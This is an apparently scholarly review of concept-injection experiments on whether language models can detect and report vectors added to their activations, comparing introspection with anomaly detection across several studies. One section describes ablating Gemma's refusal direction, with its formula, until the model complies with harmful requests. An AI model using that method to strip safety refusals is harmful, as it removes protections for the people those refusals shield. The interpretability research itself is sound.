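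In Lindsey's experiment, choosing the best layer and strength for the injection could exaggerate the main result. In this test, the same choice favours the models, so a failure at the best setting is more convincing. The choice also can't have caused the wrong answers to obsession prompts, because those trials contain no vector and are the same at every layer and strength.

The choice of prompt matters more. For each version of the question, Singh and colleagues wrote one prompt as a plain instruction and one as a conversation. Gemma showed Lindsey's pattern only with the conversation, while Qwen2.5 72B showed it with neither. For each model, their main results use the wording that reproduced the pattern, if either did. This makes sense, because failing the harder test is informative only if the model passed the easier one. But a wording that makes a model more likely to report injections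 may also make it more likely to report them when it reads an obsession prompt. Comparing the two wordings at equal false positive rates would show how much of the confusion comes from this tendency.

### What an anomaly detector would score

If the models detect only anomalies, they should recognise control trials but guess between the other two options. Near-chance performance doesn't fit this prediction. The table shows how often some idealised models would be right if the three kinds of trial were equally common.

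| Idealised model | Control trials | Obsession prompts | Injections | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "injection" | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Always answers "control" | 100% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Senses anomalies, guesses their source | 100% | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| Senses anomalies and reads the prompt | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With the plain instruction, Llama 70B's results were closer to the first row than to the third, and Gemma's were closer to the second. Adding another option to the prompt may have left these models unable to do even the original task, in which case their scores are weak evidence of what they had detected before. With the conversational wording, Llama 70B looked more like an anomaly detector, because it classified injections as injections and as prompt manipulation about equally often.

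The last row shows a weakness in the test. The obsession is written in the prompt, so a model can recognise those trials by reading. It then only has to separate injections from controls, as in Lindsey's experiment, and general anomaly detection is enough for that. A perfect score would therefore not rule out anomaly detection. A model that calls an obsession prompt an injection has missed the explanation in the prompt, which may be a failure of reading or reasoning rather than of self-monitoring.

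The three-way results are good evidence that these models don't reliably identify when a vector has been added to their activations, but weaker evidence that the successes in the two-way test came from general anomaly detection.

### An obsession prompt changes the activations too

Someone defending the original result could reply that the obsession prompt does give the model a "thought". Another of Lindsey's experiments supports this. He asked Claude models to write a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and measured how closely their activations matched the vector for that word. The models represented the word in certain layers while writing about something else. The representation was weaker when he told them not to think about the word, but still above the baseline. This happened in every model he tested.

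If the prompt "You can't stop thinking about olives" has a similar effect to injection, a model that reports an injected thought about olives may be correctly detecting that olives are unusually prominent in its activations and be wrong only about the cause. Singh and colleagues grant that a model that confuses the source of a disturbance may still be monitoring something. In an earlier version of the paper, they add that for any given injection, some prompt can probably produce similar activations, so it is unclear whether a model could tell the two apart in general. If the activations were identical at every position, inspecting them could not reveal how they arose.

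But the reply weakens the original claim. When a model says someone injected a thought, it makes a claim about what the experimenter did. If it says the same after reading an obsession prompt, all that still holds is the weaker claim that something unusual is present in its activations.

The obsession prompt also combines two changes. It is odd, and it makes a single concept prominent. A model could call it an injection for either reason, and only the first would be general anomaly detection. Two more kinds of trial would separate the reasons:

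| | One concept is prominent | No concept is prominent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | An article about olives | Normal control trial |
| Odd text | Obsession prompt | Scrambled or misspelt text |

A detector of odd states should respond to the scrambled text, and a detector of prominent concepts to the article.

Existing results suggest that oddness alone isn't always enough to make a model report an injection. When Lederman and Mahowald made Qwen 235B and Llama 405B appear to say "Bread." for no reason, neither model ever reported an injection in itself. But when a reader of Godet's post asked Qwen 2.5 14B which of five sentences contained the injected thought, it always picked the misspelt one. That model had to pick a sentence, while the two larger models could deny that anything had happened. A single odd word is also a much milder disturbance than a series of instructions to obsess.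 Giving one model more and more of these instructions would show whether false reports increase with them.

### Privileged access

Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection. They accept that concept injection meets the first, privileged access, which two other well-known tests of introspection do not meet.

In a test by Ji-An and colleagues (2025), researchers sort sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, show the model some examples with their group labels, and ask it to label new sentences. The sentences describe right and wrong actions, and one version of the labels comes from a classifier trained to tell these apart, so the model could get those labels right by judging the actions, without access to its activations. Singh and colleagues shuffled the labels before training the classifier. The classifier still found a definite direction in the activations,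 but the direction no longer matched the meaning of the sentences, and the models' accuracy fell almost to what they would get by always choosing the more common label.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict how strongly an answer they remembered, such as Paris for the capital of France, competed internally with a false one given in the prompt, such as Rome. The models chose the correct level out of three 42–54% of the time. Singh and colleagues trained linear probes that received only the initial vectors for the two names, with no sign that the answers conflicted, and the probes were right 48–57% of the time. Success therefore didn't require access to the conflict inside the model. The comparison doesn't show that the models used the same shortcut, because the probes learned from 450 examples and the models from only 30.

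An earlier version of the paper expresses privileged access through mutual information. I(t; y) must be low and I(h; y) high, where t is the text, h is the model's activations and y is the fact to report. Taken literally, this condition can't be met in an ordinary task where y is computed from the activations, because with fixed weights the text determines the activations. Anyone with the text and a copy of the model could recompute h and then y. Injection avoids the problem because the text doesn't include the experimenter's choice to add a vector. In the other tasks, privileged access has to mean something weaker, such as the model finding the answer more easily than an outsider can.

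### Second-order computation

The second condition is that the report comes from a representation about another internal state. Every layer of a language model works on activations, so using them isn't enough. A model uses its own activations to classify the sentiment of a film review, and nobody concludes that it is introspecting. Singh and colleagues make a similar point about the work of Binder and colleagues (2024), who trained models to predict their own behaviour better than other models could. A model might do this by internally computing its answer and then extracting the property it was asked about. It would have privileged access, but it wouldn't be representing the process that produced the answer.

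The threshold rule fails the second condition for a similar reason. Singh and colleagues compare it to the metal strip in a thermostat, which bends as the temperature changes. Calling the strip a representation of temperature explains nothing that its bending doesn't already explain, unless the rest of the system uses it as a stand-in for temperature. They suggest three kinds of evidence that would make self-monitoring more plausible:

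- A representation of "my processing is abnormal" should respond to different kinds of abnormality, and not just to one property of one layer.
- The model should use the signal for something else, for instance to become more cautious or to adjust its confidence.
- The signal should follow the thing it is supposed to represent and not merely a cue. For the threshold rule, researchers could test long activations without an intervention, and interventions that leave the length unchanged.

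If a model responded to many kinds of abnormality, that would complicate the usual contrast between anomaly detection and introspection. It would support the claim that the model represents abnormal processing, but count against the claim that it detects injections specifically. The three-way test from Singh and colleagues addresses only the second claim, and they acknowledge that a model could pass it without representing its own states. In the earlier version of their paper, they argued that no purely behavioural test could establish introspection. In the newest version, they give behaviour a larger role and ask for tests on which the two accounts make different predictions, as well as evidence about how the model works inside.

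### Which definition of introspection

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) describes introspection as a way of learning about one's own current or very recent mental states, but notes that no simple characterisation is widely accepted. Definitions of introspection for language models vary in how much they require.

Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a lightweight definition of introspection, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state causes the report in a suitable way. One of their examples is a model that works out from its own text whether it is running at a high or low temperature. Lindsey's internality criterion would exclude this case. Song and colleagues' definition would too, since an outsider could judge the same text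 just as well.

Under the lightweight definition, whether anomaly detection counts as introspection depends on what the model reports. The report "Something unusual is happening in me" could be accurate after either an injection or an obsession prompt, and would count as introspection in both cases, but "Someone injected a thought" is accurate only after an injection.

Under Lindsey's definition, it is enough for the model to register that a thought is unusual, so an anomaly detector could qualify if it responds to the model's own state and the model represents that state as unusual. His claim is therefore more modest than the term "introspective awareness" may suggest. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the researchers they criticise define their terms by what models can do, and object mainly to the stronger interpretation those terms invite.

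That stronger interpretation comes from philosophers who think people know their own minds through a kind of inner sense, or through thoughts about their other thoughts. Other philosophers think people work out their own mental states much as they work out other people's. On this second view, a model that noticed something odd and inferred an injection from the researcher's story would come closer to introspection. Singh and colleagues leave that possibility open, because their argument concerns a dedicated ability to inspect internal states.

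Representing one's own states need not involve conscious experience. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* imagines someone with "introspective blindsight", who reliably guesses their own mental states without any feeling of observing them. It is disputed whether this counts as introspection, even in a person, but the guesses would at least be about mental states. Singh and colleagues think detection rates can't establish whether the same is true of a model's reports. They cite Macar and colleagues' work on Gemma's circuits as a first step towards the evidence they ask for.

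## Gemma 27B: what happens inside the model when it reports an injection

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* is the fullest reply so far to the sceptical explanations. Macar and colleagues looked for the parts of Google's Gemma 3 27B that make it say "yes" after an injection. They conclude that these parts form an anomaly detector and that a general push towards agreement can't explain the result. The study isn't independent of the original one, because Lindsey advised and co-wrote it, and it came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme. But the model and the code are public, so other researchers can check it.

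### Detection rates and false positives

The researchers made vectors for 500 concepts by Lindsey's method and ran 100 injection trials with each. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, graded the replies. Gemma 3 27B did best among open models of similar size, and it most often detected the injection and correctly named the concept when the vector was injected at layer 37 of 62 with strength 4. Most of the results come from that model at that setting, so they give little indication of how often open models detect injections in general.

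Besides detection and false positives, the study measures forced identification. The researchers start the model's reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about" and count how often the model continues with the injected concept. This separates the model's ability to name the concept from its willingness to say "yes".

Gemma detected 38.2% of injections on average, with no false positives. The rate varied by concept, with 55 concepts detected in at least 90% of trials and 63 never detected. It detected garlic in every trial and silk in none. The concepts it detected tended to be concrete and vivid, whereas Opus 4.1 had done best on abstract nouns. When Gemma reported an injection, it named the right concept about half to two thirds of the time.

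The 0% false positive rate was measured on just ten different prompts. Control trials involve no concept, so their prompts differ only in the trial number, which the researchers kept between 1 and 10. Some higher numbers made Gemma report thoughts that nobody had injected, and "Trial 30" reliably produced a report of apples.

### Prompts that remove the pretext

Macar and colleagues tested whether the model says "yes" only so that it can mention the concept. They reused the prompt that lets it talk about any concept after a "no", and wrote another that rewards detection but penalises mentioning any concept. Gemma and Qwen3 235B still reported injections at moderate rates with both prompts, without false positives. Together with Lindsey's similar result for Opus 4.1, this makes it unlikely that most detections are pretexts for mentioning the concept. The penalty prompt is the weaker test because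 a vector could make the model mention a concept regardless of the stated rewards.

Both models detected fewer injections and raised more false alarms when the prompt didn't mention injections, or described them only as strong associations. Gemma still detected injections, though less often, when the researchers removed the chat formatting or swapped the roles of user and assistant. But when they recast the conversation as a story, or as a dialogue between Alice and Bob, Gemma reported injections that hadn't happened, so its reliability depends on answering as the assistant it was trained to be.

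### The ability appears with a firm "no"

Gemma's base model can't do the task. It claimed to detect a thought in 42.3% of control trials and in about 40% of injection trials at strengths up to 4. To find out which stage of post-training makes the difference, the researchers used OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers published a copy of the model after each stage. These stages include supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example replies, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one.

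| Version of OLMo 3.1 32B | Detection rate minus false positive rate |
|---|---|
| Published model after supervised fine-tuning | −11.5 points |
| Published model after DPO | +9.8 |
| Fine-tuned model plus the researchers' own DPO | +14.4 |
| The same, with preferences assigned at random | +0.6 |
| The same, with preferences reversed | −21.8 |
| Fine-tuned model plus imitation of the preferred replies | −13.5 |

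The subject of the pairs mattered surprisingly little. Pairs about code alone gave +8.3 points and multilingual pairs alone gave +14.9, so the pairs didn't need to be about the model itself. However, DPO doesn't explain the whole effect. When the researchers applied it to Gemma's base model, the gap reached only 4.6 points, compared with 38.2 in the version Google released.

Macar and colleagues conclude that preference training lets the ability emerge. However, DPO is also the first stage at which OLMo's false positive rate falls to about zero, meaning that the model almost always answers "no" when nothing has been injected. The injection may merely weaken the model's confidence in its answer. That would have no visible effect on a base model that says "yes" 42% of the time, but it would show once the default answer was "no". The negative values in the table could have a similar cause, if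 the injection makes a model that often says "yes" do so less often. They could also come from the grading, since injections make replies less coherent and an incoherent reply counts as a non-detection.

### How the injection reaches the answer

Each layer of Gemma has attention heads and an MLP, which processes each token's vector separately. Macar and colleagues replaced the output of each MLP in turn with its average output when nothing was injected. Replacing the output of layer 45's MLP had the largest effect, lowering detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. No single attention head or attention layer had a comparable effect.

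They then used transcoders, separately trained approximations of the MLPs that break their work into hundreds of thousands of features per layer. Each feature responds to something fairly specific, such as geological terms. The proposed mechanism has four steps:

1. Without an injection, a group of features in layers 45 to 61 is active at the end of the prompt and favours "no" over "yes". The researchers call them gates.
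2. An injection at layer 37 activates many features in the layers just after it. Some are specific to the concept, such as a feature for astronomical terms that responds to "constellations". Others respond to many concepts. The researchers call them evidence carriers.
3. The carriers make the gates less active. Each has a tiny effect, but the effects add up.
4. With the gates weakened, "no" loses its advantage and the model can answer "yes".

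A simplified formula shows why the direction of the injection need not matter:

gate activity = max(0, g − Σ wᵢ · max(0, dᵢ·v))

Here g is the gate's activity without an injection, v is the injected vector, dᵢ is the direction to which carrier i responds, and wᵢ is how strongly that carrier lowers the gate. A carrier that responds to v does not respond to −v, but if another carrier responds to −v, both vectors lower the gate. The most important gate in Gemma is likewise most active without an injection and becomes less active as the injection gets stronger in either direction. A similar circuit in Opus 4.1 would explain why Lindsey's reversed vectors worked about as well as the originals.

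To test the mechanism, the researchers copied feature values between runs with and without an injection.

| Change | Detection before | Detection after |
|---|---|---|
| Injection, top 200 gates reset to their normal values | 39.5% | 10.1% |
| No injection, gates given their values from an injection run | about 0% | up to 25.1% |
| Injection, 441,000 carriers reset to their normal values | 38.6% | 13.8% |
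| No injection, carriers given their values from an injection run | about 0% | about 10.5% |

About 200 gate features, out of several million, account for three quarters of the detections. Changing only these features makes the model report injections that never happened.

The evidence for the carriers is weaker. The researchers picked them because they respond to injections and have connections that lower the gates' activity. Resetting 441,000 such features undoes much of the injection itself, so a fall in detection is unsurprising. It is also unclear why Gemma detects some concepts and misses others. Resetting the carriers roughly doubled the top gate's activity for "trees", which Gemma detected in 97% of trials, and also for "monuments", which it never detected. Across concepts, the correlation between that gate's activity and detection was only −0.23.

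The same experiments support Lederman and Mahowald's separation of detection from identification. Resetting the gates removed most detections but lowered forced identification only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Resetting the carriers lowered it more, to 38.3%, so the two abilities share some early components.

### The case against yes-bias

If some concept vectors pointed in a direction that makes Gemma more likely to answer "yes", Gemma would seem to detect those concepts and miss the rest. To test this, Macar and colleagues divided the concepts into 242 that Gemma detected in at least 32% of trials and 258 that it detected less often. They subtracted one group's average vector from the other's to get a direction d. They then split every concept vector into its component along d and the remainder, and swapped one of the two parts with the matching part of a concept vector from the other group.

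| Concepts | Original vector | Component along d exchanged | Remainder exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often detected | 66.1% | 39.0% | 44.4% |
| Rarely detected | 8.8% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

The d component and the remainder mattered about equally for detection. If only d had mattered, exchanging the d component between the two groups would have swapped their detection rates, and exchanging the remainder would have had no effect.

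The researchers also subtracted one concept vector from another and injected both differences, A − B and B − A. The model detected both in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of often-detected concepts, compared with 3.2% of pairs of rarely detected ones. A single direction that promotes "yes" could account for detecting at most one difference in each pair. Resetting the 200 features that most strongly promote "yes" made no meaningful difference to detection.

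These results rule out that concept vectors simply raise the score of "yes", but not that they weaken "no" in general, which would change logit(yes) − logit(no) in the same way. The gates make this a serious possibility because they seem to be tied to the word "no" rather than to questions about the model's mind. In ordinary text, the most important gate is active just before emphatic refusals, as in "can't say no", and another is active in phrases such as "look no further". If an injection suppresses these features whatever the question, it should also make Gemma lean less towards "no" on unrelated questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids.

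Repeating the injections with control questions while measuring the gates and the logits would settle this, but Macar and colleagues report no such test. Sridharan asked a Gemma model of the same size unrelated questions under injection, and its firm "yes" answers moved towards "no". Weaker "no" features can't explain that shift, so injections must also disturb Gemma's answers in other ways.

A milder bias may also explain some of the difference in detection rates between concepts. One end of the direction d is associated with words such as "facts" and "knowledge", and the other with "confused" and "ambiguous". When the researchers injected d during ordinary conversations, Gemma's answers became more assertive and less cautious. Some concepts may therefore produce more detections because their vectors make the model's answers more assertive. But a concept's position along d explains only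 31% of the variation in detection rates. Longer vectors also didn't lead to more detections, which counts against the idea that the model simply reacts to the size of the disturbance.

### Removing refusals: a hidden ability or a lower threshold?

Post-training teaches many models to deny that they have thoughts. Macar and colleagues suspected that this habit hides detections, and that it is connected with the refusal of harmful requests. Other researchers had shown that a single direction r at each layer, the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests, largely controls refusal. The component along r can be subtracted from the activations h:

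h′ = h − w · (h·r / ‖r‖²) · r

The weight w sets how much of it to remove. The researchers tuned these weights until Gemma complied with harmful requests but still wrote coherently. They then tested the altered model at injection strength 2, because stronger injections made its replies incoherent.

| Gemma 3 27B, strength 2 | Original | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 10.8% | 63.8% |
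| Detection with the right name | 4.6% | 24.1% |
| False positives | 0.0% | 7.3% |

The researchers take this as evidence that Gemma has more introspective ability than it normally shows. The gap between the detection rate and the false positive rate grew from about 11 to 56 points, but a lower threshold for saying "yes" can produce the same growth. The odds of a "yes" on injection trials rose about fifteenfold. If the odds on control trials rose by the same factor, the false positive rate of 7.3% afterwards implies a rate of about 0.5% before. Excluding a rate that low would take roughly 550 independent control trials without a false positive.

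If the original false-positive rate was well below 0.5%, the odds of a "yes" grew more on control trials than on injection trials, which makes the comparison less favorable to the hidden-ability account. The figures therefore give no reason to think that removing refusals made Gemma better at telling the two kinds of trial apart. They do suggest that the original model could already tell them apart better than its 10.8% detection rate implied, but that its reluctance to say "yes" hid this.

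In four other models, removing the refusal direction also widened the gap between detection and false-positive rates, though only at some settings in OLMo. Removing a random direction of the same size rarely did. With only ten control trials per setting, this comparison can't settle the threshold question either.

A related experiment did not alter the refusal direction and instead used about 1,000 preference pairs to teach five models to affirm that they have internal states, or at least something that plays a similar role. Detection generally rose while false positives stayed near zero. Pairs that taught only an emotional style made false positives rise sharply. A willingness to say dramatic things is therefore not enough to improve detection while keeping false positives low, which seems to depend on whether the model denies having internal states.

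### What one learned vector adds

The researchers also trained a single vector on 8,000 examples covering 400 concepts. They added it to the output of one MLP on every trial, whether or not they injected a concept. The target answer was "Yes, I detect an injected thought", followed by the concept, for the half of the examples with an injection, and a denial for the controls. On 100 new concepts, the best version, at layer 29, raised detection by 74.7 percentage points and forced identification by 21.9, still with no false positives.

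The logit lens shows that the learned vector contains a general push towards "yes", and the most important gate is less active when the vector is present, so a lower threshold is part of the explanation. But it is a less plausible explanation for the whole gain than it was with refusals. To raise detection by 74.7 points, the vector must have multiplied the odds of a "yes" by at least 48, whatever the starting rate. The same increase in odds would raise a false positive rate of 0.1% to more than 4%.

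The vector is the same on every trial, so it can't carry any information about whether there was an injection. Gemma's existing layers must supply that information, and the vector can only change how they use it. This is the best evidence in the study for an unused ability. The gain in forced identification also supports this, because the "yes" is already in the text, so a lower threshold for answering "yes" can't improve identification.

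The ability seems to be narrow, however. The researchers tested whether the vector also helped Gemma with other kinds of self-knowledge:

| Test | Original | With the learned vector |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises a reply that someone else wrote for it | 36.3% | 16.1% |
| Mentions a hint that changed its answer, on general-knowledge questions | 37.5% | 21.5% |
| The same, on graduate-level science questions | 44.6% | 19.4% |

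The model's ability to spot false statements hardly changed. The training answers were short and confident, and Macar and colleagues think the vector also produces this style, which would make the model skip its reasoning and claim other people's text as its own. A model can therefore get better at reporting injected concepts while getting worse at reporting where an answer came from.

### Attention heads in three smaller models

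Zou and colleagues (September 2026) object that a transcoder only approximates the model, and that a second language model has to interpret the free-form replies. They therefore studied the attention heads of Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using their task with ten labelled tokens and the option to answer "none".

They trained a selection procedure to find the 32 heads in the middle layers that most affected whether the model reported any position. These "gate heads" promote a report when an injection changes their output, whereas the gate features in Gemma 27B, the larger model, promote "no" until an injection suppresses them. One or two "router heads" in a later layer help select the position.

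| Share of trials | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "None" after an injection | 37.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% |
| The same, gate heads reset | 81.5% | 60.7% | 80.7% |
| The same, gate heads reset but router heads given values from an injection run | 76.3% | 53.9% | 73.7% |
| Position reported without an injection | 10.6% | 37.2% | 12.2% |
| The same, gate heads given values from an injection run | 41.8% | 69.3% | 62.6% |

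The researchers also combined the gate heads' output from an injection at one position with the router heads' output from an injection at another. The models named the injection position used for the router heads in 38–40% of trials and the one used for the gate heads in 3–5%.

These results broadly agree with the Gemma 27B account. In both studies, resetting one group of components stops most reports even though information about the content or position of the injection is still available. The direction of the disturbance also matters more than its size in both. For concepts that the smaller models located well, the changes in the keys were only 1.1 to 1.2 times as large as for other concepts, but the gate heads' queries picked them up 1.2 to 1.8 times as strongly.

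The two studies identify different components, MLPs in one and attention heads in the other. The tasks probably explain much of this difference, because only attention can carry a signal from an earlier token to the answer. Zou and colleagues didn't examine the MLPs. They also injected at layer 0 or 3, with vectors three to six times as long as the activations, so they may have studied quite a different process.

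Zou and colleagues argue that their models don't have a generic anomaly detector, because random vectors of the same length produced no more position reports than no injection. In Qwen, the rates were 3.4% and 3.3%. But they compared unselected random vectors with their 300 preselected concepts. A fair comparison would use unselected concepts too. The result does rule out a detector that responds to any sufficiently large change.

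### Self-monitoring or an alarm

The conference abstract of *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* compares the ability to report an injection to a person's sense that "something feels off" and calls the experiment a test of "metacognitive-style monitoring". By Singh and colleagues' standard, that term applies only if Gemma represents its own state.

Macar and colleagues write that, to detect an injection, the model must recognise whether its internal state fits the context. The circuit they describe has no step that makes this comparison. A carrier for geological terms becomes more active as the "granite" vector gets stronger, which makes the gates less active. The circuit can work without using the context because geological features are normally inactive at the end of a prompt about injected thoughts. Attention could supply the context, but the researchers say its role remains unclear.

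The circuit combines evidence from many directions, so it is more sophisticated than a rule that checks the length of an activation. So far there is no sign that Gemma uses the signal for anything except answering this question. On present evidence, the circuit looks more like an anomaly detector than self-monitoring, and it is connected more to the default answer "no" than to the word "yes". Gemma's reports still depend on the altered state, which a memorised answer would not. The researchers find it hard to distinguish simulated from real introspection, and don't know whether the same circuit contributes to other reports a model makes about itself.

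Researchers could learn more by measuring the gates after a long conversation about granite. If the gates stayed active after the conversation but weakened after an injection that produced similar activity in the geological features, some part of the model would have to be taking the context into account.

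## Models trained to report injections

The learned vector in Gemma 27B left the model's own weights unchanged. Other researchers have retrained the weights, or put solved examples in the prompt, to teach models to report injections. These studies can show whether a model's activations contain enough information for accurate reports, and how much teaching a model needs before it uses that information. They are not replications, because Lindsey's claim concerns models not trained for the task.

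### A 7B model before and after training

Soon after Lindsey's results appeared, Joshua Fonseca Rivera, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, tried the test on DeepSeek 7B, a small open chat model. Without training, the model reported an injection in 1.2% of injection trials and 6.7% of control trials, and it named the right concept in 0.4%. It usually answered that it was an AI language model and could not detect thoughts.

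Fonseca Rivera's test was harder than the original because he added the vector only at the last token of the prompt and removed it before the reply. The null result is therefore weak evidence about what a 7B model could do in the original set-up. He also noticed that the model did better with examples in the prompt or a different persona, and he suspected that post-training suppresses the ability. But examples of successful reports could also simply make the model more likely to say "yes".

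He then fine-tuned the model on injections. Afterwards, it detected 95% of injections of new concepts, such as "tornado" and "octopus", and named 85% of them, with no false positives in 60 control trials.

### Seven models and 121 new concepts

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) repeated the training on seven chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used LoRA, which keeps the original weights and adds a small trained correction to them. They made vectors for 500 concepts using much the same method as Lindsey, and injected them about two thirds of the way through each model, again at the last token of the prompt.

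Half of the detection examples contained an injected concept that the model had to name. In another quarter, the prompt suggested a different concept from the injected one. The rest had either a random vector of the same length or no vector, and in both cases the model had to deny an injection. The researchers mixed in an equal number of ordinary instructions to preserve the model's other skills. Training took about four hours per model on one graphics processor.

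The 121 test concepts included abstract nouns, kinds of technical writing such as Python code, and 65 words from 13 languages.

| Model | Detection before training | Detection after | Right concept named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
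| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

No trained model raised a false alarm in this test, but in a comparison of injection positions, Gemma 2 9B raised false alarms in 4–6% of control trials, including 5% at the usual position. Detection rates also vary between experiments. Llama 3 8B detected 43.3% of injections in this test but 88% at the same depth in a comparison of layers. DeepSeek 7B's detection rate fell from 95% in Fonseca Rivera's first study to 50% in this test, perhaps because the new concepts were harder. The gains in most models are much larger than this variation, but the exact rates are uncertain.

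The models could name concepts that never appeared in training, even after the injection had stopped. Training on 500 other words can't have taught them to link a vector for "octopus" to the word, so they must have relied on something they learned earlier. Gemma 27B, without such training, could often name the injected concept when researchers supplied the answer "yes" to whether there was an injection. Much of the ability to name concepts may therefore predate the training, even if the ability to detect injections came from it.

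### Why a simple classifier would be enough

Fonseca Rivera and Africa explain with a statistical model why the training should work. Suppose that activations h on similar prompts vary around an average μ, and that the matrix Σ describes how much the values vary and how they vary together. If someone adds αv, the best test for that vector calculates

s = vᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)

and reports an injection when s passes a threshold. The score is high when the activation departs from its average in the direction of v, and departures count for more in directions that normally vary little. The injection raises the average score by α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v) standard deviations.

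With the threshold set for 1% false positives, the test would detect 9% of injections that raise the score by one standard deviation, 37% of those that raise it by two, and 95% of those that raise it by four. So detection should rise steeply once the injection is strong enough. In Gemma 2 9B, detection rose from 0% at strength 0.5 to 56% at strength 1 and 94% at strength 2.

This calculation explains the trained models' success without assuming that they monitor themselves. It requires only a weighted sum of activations and a threshold, as in a linear probe, and LoRA fine-tuning can add something similar to the weights. But a separate detector for each training concept would miss concepts that were not in the training set, so the models must use something that many concept vectors share.

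The researchers tested how broad that something is by making vectors for the same concepts in other ways and scaling them all to the same average length. The table below gives cosine similarities, which are 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

| How they made the vector | Similarity to the training method's vector | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between cluster centres | 0.91 | 96% |
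| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 91% |
| Ridge regression | 0.70 | 64% |
| First principal component | 0.29 | 1% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

Detection correlated with similarity at above 0.9. The methods that worked produced nearly the same vectors as the training method, so the transfer was modest. Fonseca Rivera and Africa conclude that the model learned to detect particular directions rather than anomalies in general. That seems right for the trained model, but the training also taught it to deny detecting random vectors, so its failure to report them isn't evidence of how an untrained model treats anomalies.

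### A shared detection direction

The researchers then measured how the injection changed the activations at each layer of the trained Gemma 2 9B, subtracting the activations without the injection from those with it. They averaged the last-layer differences over the training concepts to get a detection direction. For 18 new concepts, the similarity between the difference and this direction rose steadily from about 0.2 at the injection layer to about 0.75 at the last. Different concept vectors therefore turn towards a common direction as they pass through the model.

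They could predict the result of this rotation with the formula A·v + b, using the same matrix A and vector b for every concept. On concepts not used to fit the formula, the prediction had a similarity of 0.85 to the real difference, compared with 0.44 for a version that could only lengthen or shorten v. For "anger", the original vector slightly lowered the score of "Yes", but the transformed vector raised it strongly and lowered the score of "No" by even more.

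Adding the predicted difference directly at the last layer gave a detection probability of 0.503, almost the same as the 0.502 after a normal injection. The untransformed vector gave only 0.326. But the probability was 0.348 with no injection, so this measure barely separates trials with an injection from trials without one, even though the model detects nine injections in ten.

The convergence also comes partly from the training. A model that has learned to begin its answer to every injection with nearly the same words needs a similar change in its last layer, whatever the concept.

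A similar formula predicts how injections travel through the model without the LoRA weights (similarity 0.79), but adding its prediction to the trained model doesn't trigger detection. Fonseca Rivera and Africa infer that training redirects an existing computation. That is plausible, but the formula needn't describe a detector. Every layer of a transformer passes a disturbance on to the next, so the existing computation may have been ordinary processing that training connected to a report.

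### Training a model to find the altered sentence

In July 2026, Hahami and colleagues published a study in which they trained models to locate injections. They avoided yes-or-no questions because a general push towards "yes" explained all the apparent detection in Llama 8B. But in their appendix, they repeat the 0.999 correlation between the detection and control questions and treat it as evidence against a yes-bias. The main text's interpretation, that the correlation reflects a yes-bias, is better.

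They tested models on two tasks from earlier work: identifying which of several sentences contains an injection, and which of two sentences contains the stronger injection. Before training, every model they tried with at least two billion parameters beat chance at its best settings, but Llama 1B did not.

In training, the researchers put ten neutral sentences in the prompt, injected a vector into one of them at a random layer, and rewarded the model only for giving the correct sentence number. Each pass through the data used 1,000 examples. The results below are averages over all tested layers and strengths, on 50 new concepts.

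| Model | Finds the sentence (chance 10%) | Picks the stronger injection (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.6% to 60.6% | 30.2% to 47.8% |
| Llama 3B | 14.4% to 34.7% | 41.6% to 42.5% |
| Llama 8B | 16.8% to 28.3% | 44.1% to 48.1% |

The smallest model, Llama 1B, may have gained most because the researchers trained with injections at layers 0 to 15. That range covers all 16 of its layers but only half of Llama 8B's, and the researchers then averaged the results over all layers of each model.

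Hahami and colleagues emphasise that the models were never trained to compare injection strengths. Llama 1B's average score on comparing strengths rose from 30.2% to 52.2% after a version of the training that also taught it to name the concept. But a model that ignored the injections would score 50%, so the average is poor evidence of transfer. The best setting is more convincing, because the trained model was always right there, while the highest score at any setting before training was 49.9%. Even so, the model may not have learned a new skill, because a model that has learned to pick the most disturbed of ten sentences will also pick the more disturbed of two.

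The kind of training vector mattered here too. Llama 1B found 60.6% of the injected sentences after training on concept vectors, but only 14.9% after training on random vectors. If training had brought out a general ability to detect disturbances, random vectors should have worked better. The corresponding figures for Llama 8B are unreliable because the main results repeat the untrained scores, while the appendix gives 10.0% on both tasks.

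### Teaching by examples in the prompt

Researchers can also teach a model to report injections without changing its weights, by showing it solved examples in a conversation. In a study on the forum LessWrong, a group tried this with five open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families. The user messages were nearly identical, for instance "On the low-medium-high scale, this is", and the researchers injected a concept while the model read each one. The reply in each example gave the correct label for the injection's strength. After several examples, the model had to label a new injection itself. In another task, it had to say whether the injection was at an early, middle or late layer.

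Every model learned the layer task to some extent, and Qwen3 32B and Gemma 4 31B became nearly perfect at judging strength. These two also gave sensible labels to strengths that were not in the examples. For each model, concept and layer, the group had scaled the injections to the largest strength at which the model could still do simple arithmetic, so gross confusion is unlikely to explain the results.

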